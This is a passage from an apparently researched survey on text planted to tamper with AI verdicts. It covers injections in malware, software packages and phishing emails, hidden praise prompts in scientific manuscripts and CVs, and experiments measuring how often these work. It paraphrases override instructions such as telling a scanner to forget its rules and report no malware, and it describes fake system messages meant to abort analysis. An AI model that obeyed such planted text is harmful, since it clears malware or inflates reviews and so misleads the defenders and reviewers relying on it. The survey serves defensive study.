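The stricter rule accepted fewer wrong answers, but it rejected an even larger share of the right ones, so almost everything it accepted from the attacked pages was wrong. The size of this effect varied between models. In six of the eight combinations of model and false comment, errors with a confidence of 0.8 or above outnumbered less confident errors, counting only the tasks that the model got right with a neutral comment.

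These results also limit the lesson about borderline cases. False answers behaved roughly as the log-odds example predicts, turning 26% of Jev 1.13's correct answers into confident errors at the easiest of eight difficulty levels and 65% at the hardest. False interpretations showed the opposite pattern, with 66% at the easiest level and 11% at the hardest. A model that can do a calculation reliably will also do it reliably with the wrong figures, so text that changes what the evidence seems to mean can overturn a case far from the threshold.

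Wu and Lim found almost no confident errors, even though they tested the same version of Jev. This is probably because their planted text contained instructions for an action unrelated to the user's request, while the comments in Li and colleagues' study contained claims about the question the model had to answer. For a triage model, a false explanation of a log entry is similar to those comments.

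### What a short reasoning step changes

OpenAI offers the same underlying model, GPT-6 Luna, as both a decision model and an ordinary text-writing model, so Li and colleagues could compare the two versions on 48 of the tasks. Both were instructed to weigh outside comments against the original figures. The decision version answered 38.5% of the attacked pages correctly, while the text-writing version answered 95.8% correctly, using fewer than 30 tokens of reasoning on average. The text-writing version took an average of 1.94 seconds to respond, compared with 0.29 seconds for the decision version.

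With its reasoning turned off, the text-writing version still got 68.8% of the attacked pages right, so about half of the improvement came from a difference between the two products other than reasoning, perhaps their training. The tasks also suit a reasoning model unusually well, because the page always contained the figures needed to refute the comment, and a log entry may not contain them.

Telling the models to be careful was less reliable by itself. Across all tasks, it made false answers less successful against all four decision models but false interpretations more successful against three of them. Telling the models to ignore outside information worked better, and cut the attacker's success rate against Jev 1.13 from 61.6% to 10.1%. A triage model can't fully follow that instruction, since much of the evidence in a log comes from outsiders.

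### Large differences between models

Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, asked 14 decision models which of two answers to the same question was better. To test tampering, Subramanian added a note to the evaluator at the end of the worse answer, falsely claiming that somebody had verified that answer. Every model also had an instruction to ignore claims about grading. The note reversed 0% to 4.7% of correct verdicts in five models and 16.7% to 49.0% in the other nine.

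| Model | Accuracy without the note | Calibration error | Correct verdicts reversed by the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| DReX-Max | 83.7% | 0.024 | 0.0% |
| d1-ultra | 84.6% | 0.030 | 0.4% |
| Microsoft Decision-1 | 74.6% | 0.039 | 3.4% |
| Jev 1.14 | 82.3% | 0.019 | 23.3% |
| Mercury-Decide | 79.7% | 0.067 | 49.0% |

The accuracy figures come from one of the study's benchmarks, where the judge must pick the correct answer. A judge's accuracy and calibration on ordinary cases don't predict whether it will resist the note. Jev 1.14, the best-calibrated judge in the study, lost nearly a quarter of its correct verdicts. A lack of written output doesn't explain the losses either, because Qwen3.5-4B, a small model that writes text, lost 77.3% of its correct verdicts. Four larger text-writing judges lost between 0.4% and 2.3%.

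A model that resists one kind of embedded text may not resist another. Microsoft Decision-1 resisted the evaluator's note well, but in Li and colleagues' study at least one of the false comments succeeded against it in 84.2% of tasks. Those comments were about the evidence, and the basic instructions didn't warn the model about them.

In *DecisionRobust*, Lan, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a similar spread across a wider set of tasks. They added text, in four wordings, to the material that six decision models were judging. In the most resistant model, 16.5% of correct decisions changed under at least one wording, compared with 67.2% in the least resistant. No wording was the most effective against every model. Some decisions changed to a wrong answer other than the one the attacker wanted, so a test that counts only changes to the attacker's answer will miss part of the damage.

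Jev 1.13 lost 46.3% of its correct decisions in that test, compared with 3.3% in Wu and Lim's. The two rates don't measure quite the same thing, because Lan and colleagues counted a case as lost if any of the four wordings worked, and their text named the wrong answer directly. But a gap this large means a low rate on one set of cases is weak evidence of a low rate on another. A team choosing a model for triage would need to test it on cases like the team's own.

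### Stated confidence

In *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, Obadinma and Zhu (2025) asked models general, medical and legal questions and had them state their confidence in each answer. A program then made small changes to the wording, such as synonyms and typing errors, or added strings of trigger words, and kept whatever lowered the stated confidence. Most of the tests used Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5, with checks on two larger models.

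When the changes to wording worked, they cut stated confidence by about 20 percentage points on average. The share of questions affected ranged from under 5% to about 85%, depending on the model and on how the researchers asked for its confidence. Many answers changed as well. The attacks also widened the gap between the stated confidence and the probabilities the model had computed, so a team can't substitute one for the other. Asking for a verbal rating instead of a percentage made little difference.

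Attacks aimed only at the answer barely changed the model's stated confidence. On a standard set of sentences altered to cause errors, without regard to confidence, accuracy fell but average confidence dropped by at most five points. The researchers also deleted words from the questions, starting with the most important. The answers changed more and more often, but average confidence stayed within 15 points of its original level even with most of the question gone. Stated confidence shifted a great deal only when the prompt contained an explicit request for the model to be more or less confident.

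These models are old, and the attacks used small edits and odd strings of words rather than plausible false claims. The researchers tried to lower confidence but did not test how easily an attacker could raise it. Still, a verdict of "95% confident" may reflect little more than the model's tendency to write high numbers. If a newer model has the same tendency, an attacker who changes its answer will usually not need to add instructions to make it sound confident.

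### Low confidence as a warning sign

On ordinary cases, low confidence helps to find mistakes. Subramanian used a decision model called pplx-decider to judge every item in a benchmark, then passed the 17% with the lowest confidence to Claude Opus 5.5. The combination scored 91.7%, the same as Opus scored when it judged every item. None of those items contained planted text.

Tampering breaks this arrangement because a strong attack can leave the model confident in the wrong verdict. With two options, confidence is the probability of the more likely one, so it falls as an attack pushes the model toward the other label and rises again after the label changes. In the case that started at 0.95 for "malicious", a shift of −3 in log-odds changes the label to "harmless" with a confidence of 0.51, and a sensible threshold would send that to a person. A shift of −6 gives "harmless" with a confidence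 of about 0.96, and the case closes without review. A rule that reviews only uncertain verdicts therefore misses the most effective attacks.

A fall in the right answer's probability is a more consistent sign of tampering. In Li and colleagues' experiment, that probability fell in 87% to 99% of the tasks that a model had answered correctly with a neutral comment, including many in which the model's answer stayed correct. But detecting the fall requires a version of the case without the planted text for comparison. The fall also has to stand out from ordinary variation, since some models return slightly different probabilities for identical requests. Subramanian measured an average difference of 0.014 for Jev 1.14 and 0.039 for d1-ultra. The d1-ultra figure is nearly as large as the average shift that Wu and Lim's attacks produced.

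## Attempts found in malware and phishing, and how often they work

In the experiments described so far, researchers wrote the misleading text. Attackers have been planting text of their own in malware since at least early 2025, and more recently in phishing emails. Reports on these cases often blur three claims that need different evidence:

- Attempt: someone planted text meant to sway an AI model. Finding the text is usually enough to establish this.
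- Success in a test: the text changed a model's verdict when researchers tried it. This takes a comparison of verdicts with and without the text.
- Success in a real intrusion: a product in everyday use returned a false verdict because of the text, during an actual attack. This takes the verdict the product gave at the time, and good reason to think it would have been right without the text.

Many attempts have been documented publicly, and a few studies report that attempts succeeded in tests. No public report establishes that one succeeded in a real intrusion.

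### Text that asks for a clean verdict

Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) was the first public account of malware containing text meant to persuade an AI model to clear it. In early June 2025, someone in the Netherlands uploaded an unfinished program called Skynet to VirusTotal, a website that runs files through many security products and shares them with researchers. The program contained a passage telling any model to forget its instructions and report that it had found no malware. In the only reported test, Check Point Research tried it on two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, and both carried on with their task. *AI Evasion* (2025), a shorter Check Point account, adds that the model called the file malicious and pointed out the attempted injection. Plain commands also did poorly in Pandey and Bhujang's synthetic logs.

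FRUITSHELL, a short script that gives an attacker remote control of a victim's computer, has had more imitators. A comment at the top says that AI models need not analyse the file because it only generates prime numbers, but the script contains no code to do so. Comments have no effect when a script runs, so this one is there only for a model to read. In *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, Fetterman (2026) of Cisco's security research group, Talos, calls FRUITSHELL the first malware of its type and cites a report by Google's threat researchers that attackers were using it. Recorded Future's *AI Malware* describes it as a tool for penetration testers, whom organisations hire to attack their own systems. Criminals also use testers' tools, so both descriptions can be true, and a copy of FRUITSHELL is not always evidence of a crime.

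In the 15 months after the script first appeared on VirusTotal, Talos found the same comment, word for word, in nine other scripts by at least four different actors. None of the nine was a version of FRUITSHELL, so the actors had copied only the comment, evidently expecting a model to read their scripts. But the spread of the comment is poor evidence that it works, because copying it takes almost no effort and an attacker rarely sees the verdict of a victim's scanner.

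Other attempts target the scanners that check software packages. Programmers build much of their software from packages that strangers publish in public registries, and security companies increasingly use language models to look for malicious packages. Koi Security found one in npm, the main registry for JavaScript, that posed as an add-on to a popular code checker. It contained a sentence that the program never used, claiming that the code was legitimate and tested internally. When The Hacker News (2025) reported on the package in December, people had downloaded it 18,988 times and it was still available.

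OSV's *MAL-2024-1019* (2024), an entry in a public database of software flaws, had listed the package as malicious since 20 February 2024. The package stayed available anyway, so its survival and downloads are not evidence that the sentence led an AI to a false verdict.

The Hades campaign did more damage. In June 2026, attackers added malicious code to real Python packages for biology and machine learning. StepSecurity (2026) lists seven. Text at the start of the main malicious file instructed any model reading it to ignore the scrambled code below, classify the package as clean and write a reassuring report. StepSecurity warns that such text can make scanners miss malware, but describes no test of this. According to SC Media, researchers at Socket, another security company, said that conventional checks of a program's structure and behaviour still worked, and that the trick was practical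 only against naive systems that rely on a language model first.

Hades could also spread without fooling an AI. The malware stole developers' publishing credentials and used them to release infected versions of their packages, with valid certificates of origin. The number of infected packages therefore doesn't measure how well the planted text worked.

The phishing cases are more recent. On 7 October 2026, Barracuda, an email security company, described a campaign whose emails contained a lure for the recipient and hidden instructions for the recipient's AI assistant. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reports that the sample email looked like ordinary internal mail and had a password-protected attachment, which security software has trouble inspecting. The hidden text could lead an assistant to describe the email as legitimate or urgent when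 summarizing the inbox. In another of Barracuda's examples, hidden text in an invoice email told the assistant to add a false priority task to change a supplier's payment details.

A summary that vouches for a phishing email gives a false verdict to the person the attacker wants to deceive. But Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was, and Mascellino reports no case of an assistant passing on the false claim. The sample also had a public-sector address and a trusted spam score, which help a message get past filters that judge senders by reputation, independently of the hidden instructions.

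Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) also began with a real example. Cloudflare runs customers' scripts on its own network and uses language models to check them for abuse. In March 2026, during a surge in scripts that used its platform to relay internet traffic, its researchers noticed a script containing thousands of lines of repetitive notices to AI models, in several languages. This prompted the company to test how well such notices work.

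### Text meant to stop the analysis

SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) describes a program for Apple computers that can steal browser data and saved passwords. The program contains 38 fake system messages about problems such as expired credentials, full disks and memory failures, formatted like the messages an analysis tool sends to its own model. The fake messages are meant to make the model's session appear broken, so that the model aborts the analysis, cuts it short or refuses to continue. SentinelLABS attributes the program with high confidence to a cluster of activity aligned with North Korea.

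SentinelLABS did not test whether the fake messages work. None of the static scanners on VirusTotal detected the file in June 2026, but such scanners mostly look for known patterns, so their failure is not evidence that the messages would sway a language model.

GuardBreaker is a technique that exploits a model's safety training. ESET's *GuardBreaker* (2026) reports that UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, used it in a script early in an attack on a target in Ukraine. A comment in the script asked for help building a nuclear weapon. A model trained to decline such requests might refuse to continue and never reach the malicious code, which installed another of the group's programs. This is the clearest case of planted text in a real attack. ESET takes the comment as a sign that the group expected an AI system among the target's defences, but the comment's presence doesn't establish that a scanner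 read it or refused to continue.

Even if a model does refuse, nobody has yet judged the file harmless. What happens next depends on the software around the model. Suppose the model returns no usable verdict for a share *u* of harmful files, and detects a share *d* of the rest. If the software lets files without a verdict through, the share of harmful files it stops is

(1 − *u*)*d*.

If it holds those files for a person who recognises them as harmful, the share is

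(1 − *u*)*d* + *u*.

If a model normally detects 90% of harmful files and planted text makes it give up on 40% of them, a pipeline that clears files when the analysis is unfinished stops only 54% of harmful files. A pipeline that holds those files for review stops 94%, slightly more than without the attack. Reviewing them takes up analysts' time, and an attacker could waste more of it by sending many harmless files that make the model refuse.

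A company can end up with the first system by accident. For example, a program may block a file only when it receives the word "malicious", so an error message or an empty reply has the same effect as a clean verdict. Cloudflare raises this concern because two of the flagship models it tested sometimes returned garbled text or refusals when a script contained 1,000 or more false notices.

An analysis that stops early can be harder to notice than a refusal, because the model may still give a normal-looking verdict on the part it read. If Gaslight's messages led a model to stop halfway and report nothing harmful, that would be verdict tampering, and counting missing verdicts wouldn't reveal it. ESET mentions an npm package that seems to aim for something similar. Its main file repeated a short phrase tens of thousands of times before the malicious code, apparently to exhaust the model's text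 limit.

The Hades attackers combined the two approaches. ESET cites Socket's finding that the packages contained both fabricated instructions and material likely to trigger a refusal. A scanner that handled refusals safely would still have had to resist the request for a clean report.

### The Talos tests

Talos collected 84 samples from four malware families, including FRUITSHELL, between January 2025 and July 2026. Fetterman reports that in Talos's tests, the best techniques steered the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of runs. This is the best public figure for text that real attackers have used, and the tests show that some of their techniques can work on some models.

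The one-third figure describes the best techniques, and the others did worse, so it doesn't show that planted text gets a third of malware past AI scanners. Outcomes in the attacker's favour may also include more than false "harmless" labels, since Talos's category covers text meant to obstruct analysis as well as text meant to mislead it.

The risk to a defender also depends on how the successes were spread over the runs. If every file had an independent 35% chance of fooling a model on each run, a scanner that ran the model three times and flagged a file after any "malicious" verdict would miss about 4% of files (0.35³ ≈ 0.043). But if a technique always fooled some models and never fooled others, running the same model again wouldn't help, and the defender would need a different model.

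### The Cloudflare tests

Cloudflare's researchers took 100 scripts they had already confirmed as malicious or abusive and added comments with false assurances for AI models, varying the number and language of the comments. Seven unnamed models (four cheaper, faster ones and three flagships) then judged the scripts in 18,400 calls. An earlier round of 2,700 calls, using short extracts, had suggested that the assurances mostly backfired, because most of the cheaper models treated large numbers of them as a sign of malice. The larger experiment used longer scripts and scattered the comments through the code.

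| Scripts | Average detection rate |
|---|---|
| No added comments | 67.3% |
| Comments make up less than 1% of the file | 53.3% |
| Comments make up more than 25% of the file | 99% |
| Files under 500 KB, with or without comments | Nearly 100% |
| Files over 3 MB, with or without comments | 12–18% |

Cloudflare concludes that a few false assurances can bias a model towards a clean verdict, while heavy repetition exposes the attack. This is plausible, but the averages are weaker evidence for it than they seem, because the share of a file taken up by comments depends on the file's size.

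If each comment is 100 characters long, twenty comments come to about 2 KB, which is less than 1% of the total only in files larger than 200 KB. A thousand comments come to about 100 KB, which is more than 25% only in files smaller than 400 KB. The sparse-comment group therefore probably contains more than its share of large files, which the models usually missed anyway, and the dense-comment group is probably mostly small files, which they nearly always caught.

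This could account for both results. Suppose, for simplicity, that models detect every small script and 15% of large ones, regardless of their comments. If 39% of the scripts are large, average detection is 67%. In a group where 55% are large, it is 53%, the same drop that Cloudflare measured, even though the comments have no effect.

The results for individual models are better evidence, because they come from the same 100 scripts with different numbers of comments. One of the cheaper models detected 90% of the scripts without comments but 67% when the researchers added 20. Another model's detection rate rose to 91% at 1,000 comments. A third did worse with comments than without, but the number of comments made little difference. One flagship model was largely unaffected by small numbers of comments, but its detection rate rose from 67% to 76% at 1,000. False assurances can therefore change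 verdicts, but the direction depends on the model. One model also flagged 14 percentage points more scripts when the same code had comments in Russian.

Another weakness of the 99% figure is that it measures detection only among usable verdicts. Cloudflare excluded malformed replies, and two flagship models often failed to produce a proper answer when there were very many comments. If a system lets unanswered cases through, heavy repetition could help the attacker even if every usable verdict were correct.

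Large files hurt detection more than any injected wording did. Part of the reason is that none of the models could read a script of more than 3 MB in full. Their limits ranged from 376 KB to 2.8 MB, so the researchers had to shorten 47 of the 100 scripts, and may sometimes have cut the malicious lines. But Cloudflare found that models also missed malicious code in scripts that fit, when thousands of lines of ordinary library code surrounded it. Removing comments before analysis would not help with this, but a program can easily measure a file's length and send the longest files for a different kind of check.

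The study has no harmless scripts for comparison. A model that flagged every script containing a notice to AI would have scored very well, and the results don't show how many harmless scripts it would also have flagged. The number of calls also makes the results look more precise than they are. The study ran each model about 26 times on each script, but it used only 100 scripts, all from one company's platform.

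Neither study sets an upper limit on what a determined attacker could achieve. Cloudflare's researchers inserted their comments with a program, which they note may be less subtle than an attacker's own. Talos studied techniques already used by attackers who largely did not know how defenders' models would respond. When Alexopoulos and colleagues had a model revise its text in response to a code reviewer's verdicts, nearly every attempt eventually succeeded.

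### What a real success would require

The victim of a real intrusion could in principle show that planted text caused an AI scanner to clear a malicious file. The scanner's records would contain its original verdict, and the investigation of the break-in would establish the correct one. Investigators could then remove the planted text and run the scanner several times on both versions of the file. If it consistently cleared the file with the text and flagged it without, the text very probably caused the error. The test would need the same version of the model, which the vendor may have replaced by then.

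No published case includes this evidence. One reason to expect few such reports is that most public information about these attempts comes from security companies, which gain attention by finding a new trick in malware but have little to gain by announcing that it fooled their own product.

Many of the samples may never have been part of an intrusion. Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) examined 405 malware samples with some connection to AI, ranging from programs that call a language model to ones that merely had "ChatGPT" in their filename. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, searched for the samples on customers' computers and found 12. About 97% of the samples seemed to exist only on VirusTotal and in test environments. Many of these were researchers' demonstrations, and others came from organisations testing their own defences.

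That collection was not limited to malware with planted text, and the records from customers' computers end in June 2025, before most of the cases described here, so we can't use it to estimate how often planted text reaches victims now. But it is a good reason not to assume that every new sample on VirusTotal was used in an attack.

### Which attempts come to light

Failed attempts are also more likely to come to light than successful ones, because a success ends the investigation. This can badly distort the public record. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts, and defenders find the planted text in 30% of the failures but only 2% of the successes. If 5% of the attempts succeed, defenders will know of 285 failures and one success, a known success rate of 0.3%. If 35% succeed, they will know of 195 failures and seven successes, a known success rate of 3.5%. Someone who looked only at the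 known attempts would conclude in both cases that the method hardly ever works. These rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but they show why a long list of failures is weak evidence that planted text usually fails.

The bias has limits, because defenders don't depend entirely on AI verdicts to find malware. The Gaslight sample, for instance, was found through an update to Apple's built-in malware protection, which recognised that exact file. Investigators also work backwards from break-ins, regardless of any earlier scanner verdict. If planted text were regularly getting malware past AI scanners, some of those investigations should eventually find it. The lack of a confirmed case is therefore evidence against frequent success, but only weak evidence, since an investigator who finds the text still has to show that it affected a verdict.

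The way researchers search also biases the sample towards obvious wording. The toolkit that Talos uses to hunt for malware involving AI, described in *Introducing CAIRN* (Fetterman, 2026), filters for language addressed to models. Koi Security's scanner flagged the npm package because of the planted sentence itself. Such searches are good at finding comments that address AI models by name, but a false technical remark of the kind Wu and Nita-Rotaru tested looks like any other programmer's comment. The script that prompted Cloudflare's study had thousands of lines of notices to AI, and a script with a single plausible sentence would have been much easier to overlook.

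## Hidden text in scientific papers, job applications and medical images

Security teams expect malware writers to deceive them. Conferences and employers are more trusting, but they also judge people by what those people wrote. If a language model reads a paper or a CV, the author has the motive and the opportunity to plant text in it.

### The manuscripts of July 2025

In July 2025 the news outlet Nikkei Asia reported that researchers had hidden instructions to AI reviewers in papers on arXiv, a website where scientists post manuscripts, often before peer review. Human readers couldn't see the instructions, but software that extracts the text from a file would pass them to a model. Nikkei found 17 such papers from 14 institutions in eight countries (Crouse, 2025, *Hidden AI Prompts Trick Academics Into Giving Research Papers Only Positive Comments*). Journalists at Nature separately found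 18, whose authors listed 44 institutions in 11 countries (Smithsonian magazine, *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers*).

*Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) also found 18 manuscripts with hidden prompts and sorted the prompts by their instructions. Ten instructed the model only to write a positive review, three to recommend acceptance, and two to do both. The other three outlined the whole review, listing strengths to praise and instructing the model to limit criticism to small, easily fixed points. A review that follows such an outline would look more normal than one with no criticism.

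The true number is probably higher, because Lin's search for typical phrases misses unusual wording, and authors can hide text in the version they submit and remove it before posting the paper publicly. The same searches found nothing on four other preprint sites. Many of the instructions were identical, which Lin takes as a sign that authors copied them from one another.

One author called the practice inappropriate and planned to withdraw the paper. Another defended it as a way to counter lazy reviewers who use AI. ICML, a large machine-learning conference, learned of the problem after choosing its 2025 papers and found a handful of cases among those accepted. It let the papers stand because the conference was about a week away, but reported the authors to its oversight committee and board. ICML's *Publication Ethics* now describes hidden text intended to get a favourable AI review as scientific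 misconduct. ICLR, another leading conference, adopted a similar rule for 2026.

### Whether hidden requests for praise work

The instructions in the real manuscripts may have achieved nothing. In *Publish to Perish*, Collu, Salviati and colleagues (2025) added five of them to two papers rejected by ICLR, then had GPT-4o review each version 40 times. The instructions had no measurable effect on the scores, but the scores had little room to rise. In an earlier trial, GPT-4o had given the unaltered papers averages of 8.3 and 8 out of 10. Text that the researchers wrote themselves was more effective, raising the average score that OpenAI's o3 gave the same two papers from 6.4 to as much as 9.4.

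In *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, Keuper (2025) ran a much larger test, with ten models and 1,000 papers submitted to ICLR in 2024. Each model reviewed every paper three times: once without injected text, once with a sentence calling the paper very good and asking for high scores, and once with a sentence calling it very bad and asking for low ones. The table shows the share of papers rated positively (borderline accept or better) by the five models that always used the rating scale correctly.

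| Model | No injected text | Request for high scores | Request for low scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Medium | 99% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-5 nano | 94% | 99% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 54% | 100% | 0% |

Keuper's headline result is that simple injected text can raise acceptance to 100%, but Mistral Medium's acceptance rate was already 99% without it. Although the prompt included the fact that ICLR accepts fewer than a quarter of papers, all five models gave positive ratings more often than the human reviewers, who did so in 43% of their reviews.

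A high score therefore gives an editor very little reason to suspect the author of tampering. Gemini 2.5 Pro is only 1.06 times as likely to give a positive rating with the request for high scores as without it (100% against 94%). The requests for low scores are better evidence of how much the text controlled the verdict, because ratings could fall much further than they could rise. These requests cut Mistral Medium's positive ratings from 99% to zero.

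Three of the remaining models, DeepSeek-R1, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, barely responded to either request. They also gave more than half of the papers ratings that aren't on the ICLR scale, so they may have ignored the injected text only because they were bad at following instructions in general.

Keuper's set-up probably also made the attack easier than it would be in practice. The injected sentence came before the paper in the user's message, so the model had little evidence that the paper's author had written it.

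### A higher score, an accepted paper and a softer critique

Hidden text can raise a score without changing the decision, and it can make a review milder without changing the score. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, measured three outcomes separately:

- Higher score: the paper's rating is higher with the hidden text than without it.
- Crossing the acceptance line: a paper that the model first rated below 8 out of 10 now gets 8 or more.
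- Softer critique: the written review contains fewer negative remarks than before.

Researchers had 12 models review 898 papers from three conferences (NeurIPS 2022, ICLR 2023 and ICLR 2025), each with and without one hidden instruction. The instruction was a stock command like those found in the real manuscripts, disguised so that human readers would see harmless text instead. The table shows results for five of the models on the NeurIPS papers. The last three columns are shares of the papers that the model first rated below 8.

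| Model | Papers first rated below 8 | Higher score | Crosses the line | Softer critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 28.0% | 96.4% | 94.1% | 35.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 44.3% | 74.2% | 65.4% | 49.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 79.3% | 20.2% | 8.0% | 34.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 99.7% | 22.1% | 0.0% | 34.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99.7% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 37.5% |

The first column matters because a model that already gives high scores has few papers left to raise. GPT-4o-mini had already given 72% of the papers an 8 or better. The hidden text raised nearly all the rest to that level, about 26% of the whole set. Llama 3.3 is an extreme case. Its score rose for every paper it had first rated below 8, but there were only about 20 of them. Even without hidden text, it rated the NeurIPS papers an average of 2.43 points higher than the human reviewers did.

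The results for GPT-5.4 mini show why the first two outcomes need separate measures. The model's scores rose for more than a fifth of the papers, but none reached 8. Such a rise could still matter to an editor who ranks papers by average score. The comparison also depends on the rating scale. ICLR allows only the scores 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 10, so any increase for a paper rated 6 raises it to at least 8.

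The figures for softer critique are harder to interpret. Between 34% and 50% of the reviews in the table had fewer negative remarks, including reviews by models whose scores hardly changed. But random variation between reviews would lower the number of negative remarks in nearly half of all pairs. A drop in a third of the reviews is therefore evidence of tampering only if drops are less common between two reviews of the same unaltered paper. The small score increases for the most resistant models could also be random variation.

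The results also varied between conferences that used the same rating scale. The hidden instruction moved 92% of the papers GPT-4o-mini had rated low over the threshold at ICLR 2023, but only 26% at ICLR 2025.

### One model, three different answers

In *When Reject Turns into Accept*, Sahoo, Prasad and colleagues (2025) tried 15 kinds of hidden text on 13 models. Some of the texts disguised the request with odd symbols or spelling, some presented the review as a different task, such as testing software, and some falsely claimed that experts admired the paper. The models scored each paper out of 35, and the total determined the decision.

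The most effective text raised the acceptance rate of Mistral Small, an open model with 22 billion parameters, by 86 percentage points. The five commercial models, which each reviewed only 50 papers, were much more resistant. The largest increase among them was 13 points, or about six papers, for Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of the 15 texts made GPT-5 accept more papers, and false claims of a consensus in the paper's favour lowered GPT-5's average score by about one point.

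These acceptance rates cover both real research and blank conference templates, which have headings and formatting but no scientific content. The templates made up 30 of the 200 documents that the open models reviewed and 15 of the 50 that the commercial models reviewed. Accepting a blank template is an obvious mistake, but it is little evidence of how easily hidden text could promote a mediocre paper.

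All three studies tested GPT-5 mini, with very different results. In Keuper's experiment, injected text raised the model's share of positive ratings by 46 percentage points. In Li and colleagues' experiment, it moved 7% to 8% of low-rated papers over the acceptance threshold. In Sahoo and colleagues' experiment, it produced no extra acceptances, although one text raised the average score by 1.84 points out of 35. The studies differed in the text's wording and apparent source, the papers and the definition of acceptance, so none of these figures is a fixed property of the model, and it isn't possible to say which difference mattered most.

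A successful attack on one AI reviewer also might not get a paper accepted, because most papers have several reviewers. Lin cites an earlier experiment in which injected text raised the average score a model gave from 5.34 to 7.99. If one of a paper's four reviewers used that model and copied its score, the paper's average would rise by about 0.66 points.

Sahoo and colleagues cite an estimate by Pangram, a company that sells software for detecting AI text, that AI wrote up to 21% of reviews at conferences such as ICLR. If each of a paper's four reviewers independently had a 21% chance of using AI to write their review, at least one would do so for 61% of papers, but three or more would for only 3%. Hidden text could therefore reach a model for many papers but would rarely influence most of a paper's reviews. The text is most likely to matter for borderline papers, where half a point can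 change the outcome.

### Hidden text as a trap

The author who defended the practice argued in effect that hidden text harms only reviewers who break the rules. If a conference forbids reviewers to use AI and they all comply, the text has no effect because no model reads it.

This is true, but it doesn't excuse a request for praise. ICML compares such a request to offering a reviewer a bribe, which is misconduct even though reviewers aren't supposed to take bribes. The argument also assumes that all AI reviewing is forbidden, but some of it is official. For its 2026 conference, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) gave every paper an AI-written review alongside the human ones, so text that sways the AI review doesn't expose anyone breaking a rule.

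A request for praise is also a bad trap. To catch a reviewer using a model, an author needs the model to write something that a person would be very unlikely to write. People often write positive reviews, and the models in Keuper's test wrote them for most papers even without hidden instructions. An author who received one would learn almost nothing about who wrote it, but would benefit from the score. Lin notes that a real trap would use a neutral or plainly absurd instruction, such as one to review a different paper. All 18 manuscripts that Lin found contained instructions that would help the author if followed.

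Collu and colleagues distinguish three aims an author might have for hiding text in a paper: to obtain praise, to make the model leave a recognisable mark in the review, or to make it refuse to write the review. Only the first is an attempt at verdict tampering, because a mark exposes the use of AI without necessarily changing the judgment, and a refusal leaves the reviewer with no verdict to submit.

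ICML used the second approach in 2026. Some reviewers worked under a policy that banned language models, and others under one that allowed them for limited help. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) explains how the organisers enforced the ban. For each paper, they drew two phrases at random from a list of 170,000 and hid in the file an instruction to include both in the review. The chance of drawing any particular pair was below one in ten billion. A person also checked every flagged review, in case the reviewer had noticed the instruction and mentioned it.

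The organisers found both phrases in 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, written by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use AI. They removed those reviews. They also rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, because the person reviewing on behalf of each paper's authors had broken that agreement. The organisers estimated the probability that they had wrongly flagged even one review at 0.0001.

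The method catches only careless reviewers. Others could find the instruction, rewrite the model's text or use a model that didn't comply, and the trap was public knowledge for most of the reviewing period, so the 1% is a minimum. It also suggests that models still readily follow instructions inside a document. In the organisers' tests shortly before the submission deadline, most leading models did so more than 80% of the time. A request to include a phrase is harmless, so a model may follow it and still ignore a request for a high score. But if developers taught models to ignore all instructions in documents, the trap would stop working too.

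Even a neutral trap can lead a reviewer to penalise an innocent author. NeurIPS hid similar instructions in papers it sent to reviewers in 2026. Sören Auer, a computer scientist, told The Transmitter (*Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*, 2026) that he had first rejected a paper because he thought its authors had planted the text. He withdrew his objection after finding hidden text in a second paper and seeing other researchers discuss it. The organisers say that when reviewers ask about the text, they tell them not to penalise the paper, but a reviewer who doesn't ask may never learn that the conference planted it. Auer also objected that the trap treats reviewers as suspects. Nihar Shah, who led the ICML effort, said researchers there had strongly supported it.

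### Job applications and product recommendations

Job applicants used hidden text before researchers did. *Hiding Prompt Injections in Academic Papers* (Schneier, 2025) calls its use in manuscripts an obvious extension of putting instructions in CVs for the software that sorts them. The incentive is stronger in hiring, because a vacancy may attract hundreds of applications and a person may read only the few that the software ranks highest. A paper that gets a bad AI review still has other reviewers.

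An employer also has less chance of discovering the mistake. If hidden text moves one applicant into a shortlist of ten, it moves another out, and the employer never learns how the excluded applicant would have performed. The successful applicant may even do the job well, which makes it hard to call the model's verdict false. The employer can still establish that the ranking rested partly on something other than qualifications.

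Text on web pages can bias an AI in a similar way. In early 2023 the researcher Mark Riedl got Microsoft's Bing to describe him as an expert on time travel. That March another researcher, Arvind Narayanan, showed that hidden text on a personal web page could make Bing's model give false information. Both demonstrations were harmless, but by February 2026 Microsoft was reporting that companies had hidden text in web pages to win recommendations from AI assistants.

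Ordinary advertising copy on the same page is not tampering, and neither is an honest cover letter. Shoppers expect a seller to praise its own product and can discount the praise. Hidden text takes away that chance because the assistant presents the praise as its own opinion. It also harms competitors, who may lose a sale without knowing that a comparison took place.

### Medical images

Whether a paper deserves acceptance is partly a matter of opinion, so a score changed by hidden text is not always wrong. Medical images allow a stricter test because a biopsy can establish whether a patient has cancer.

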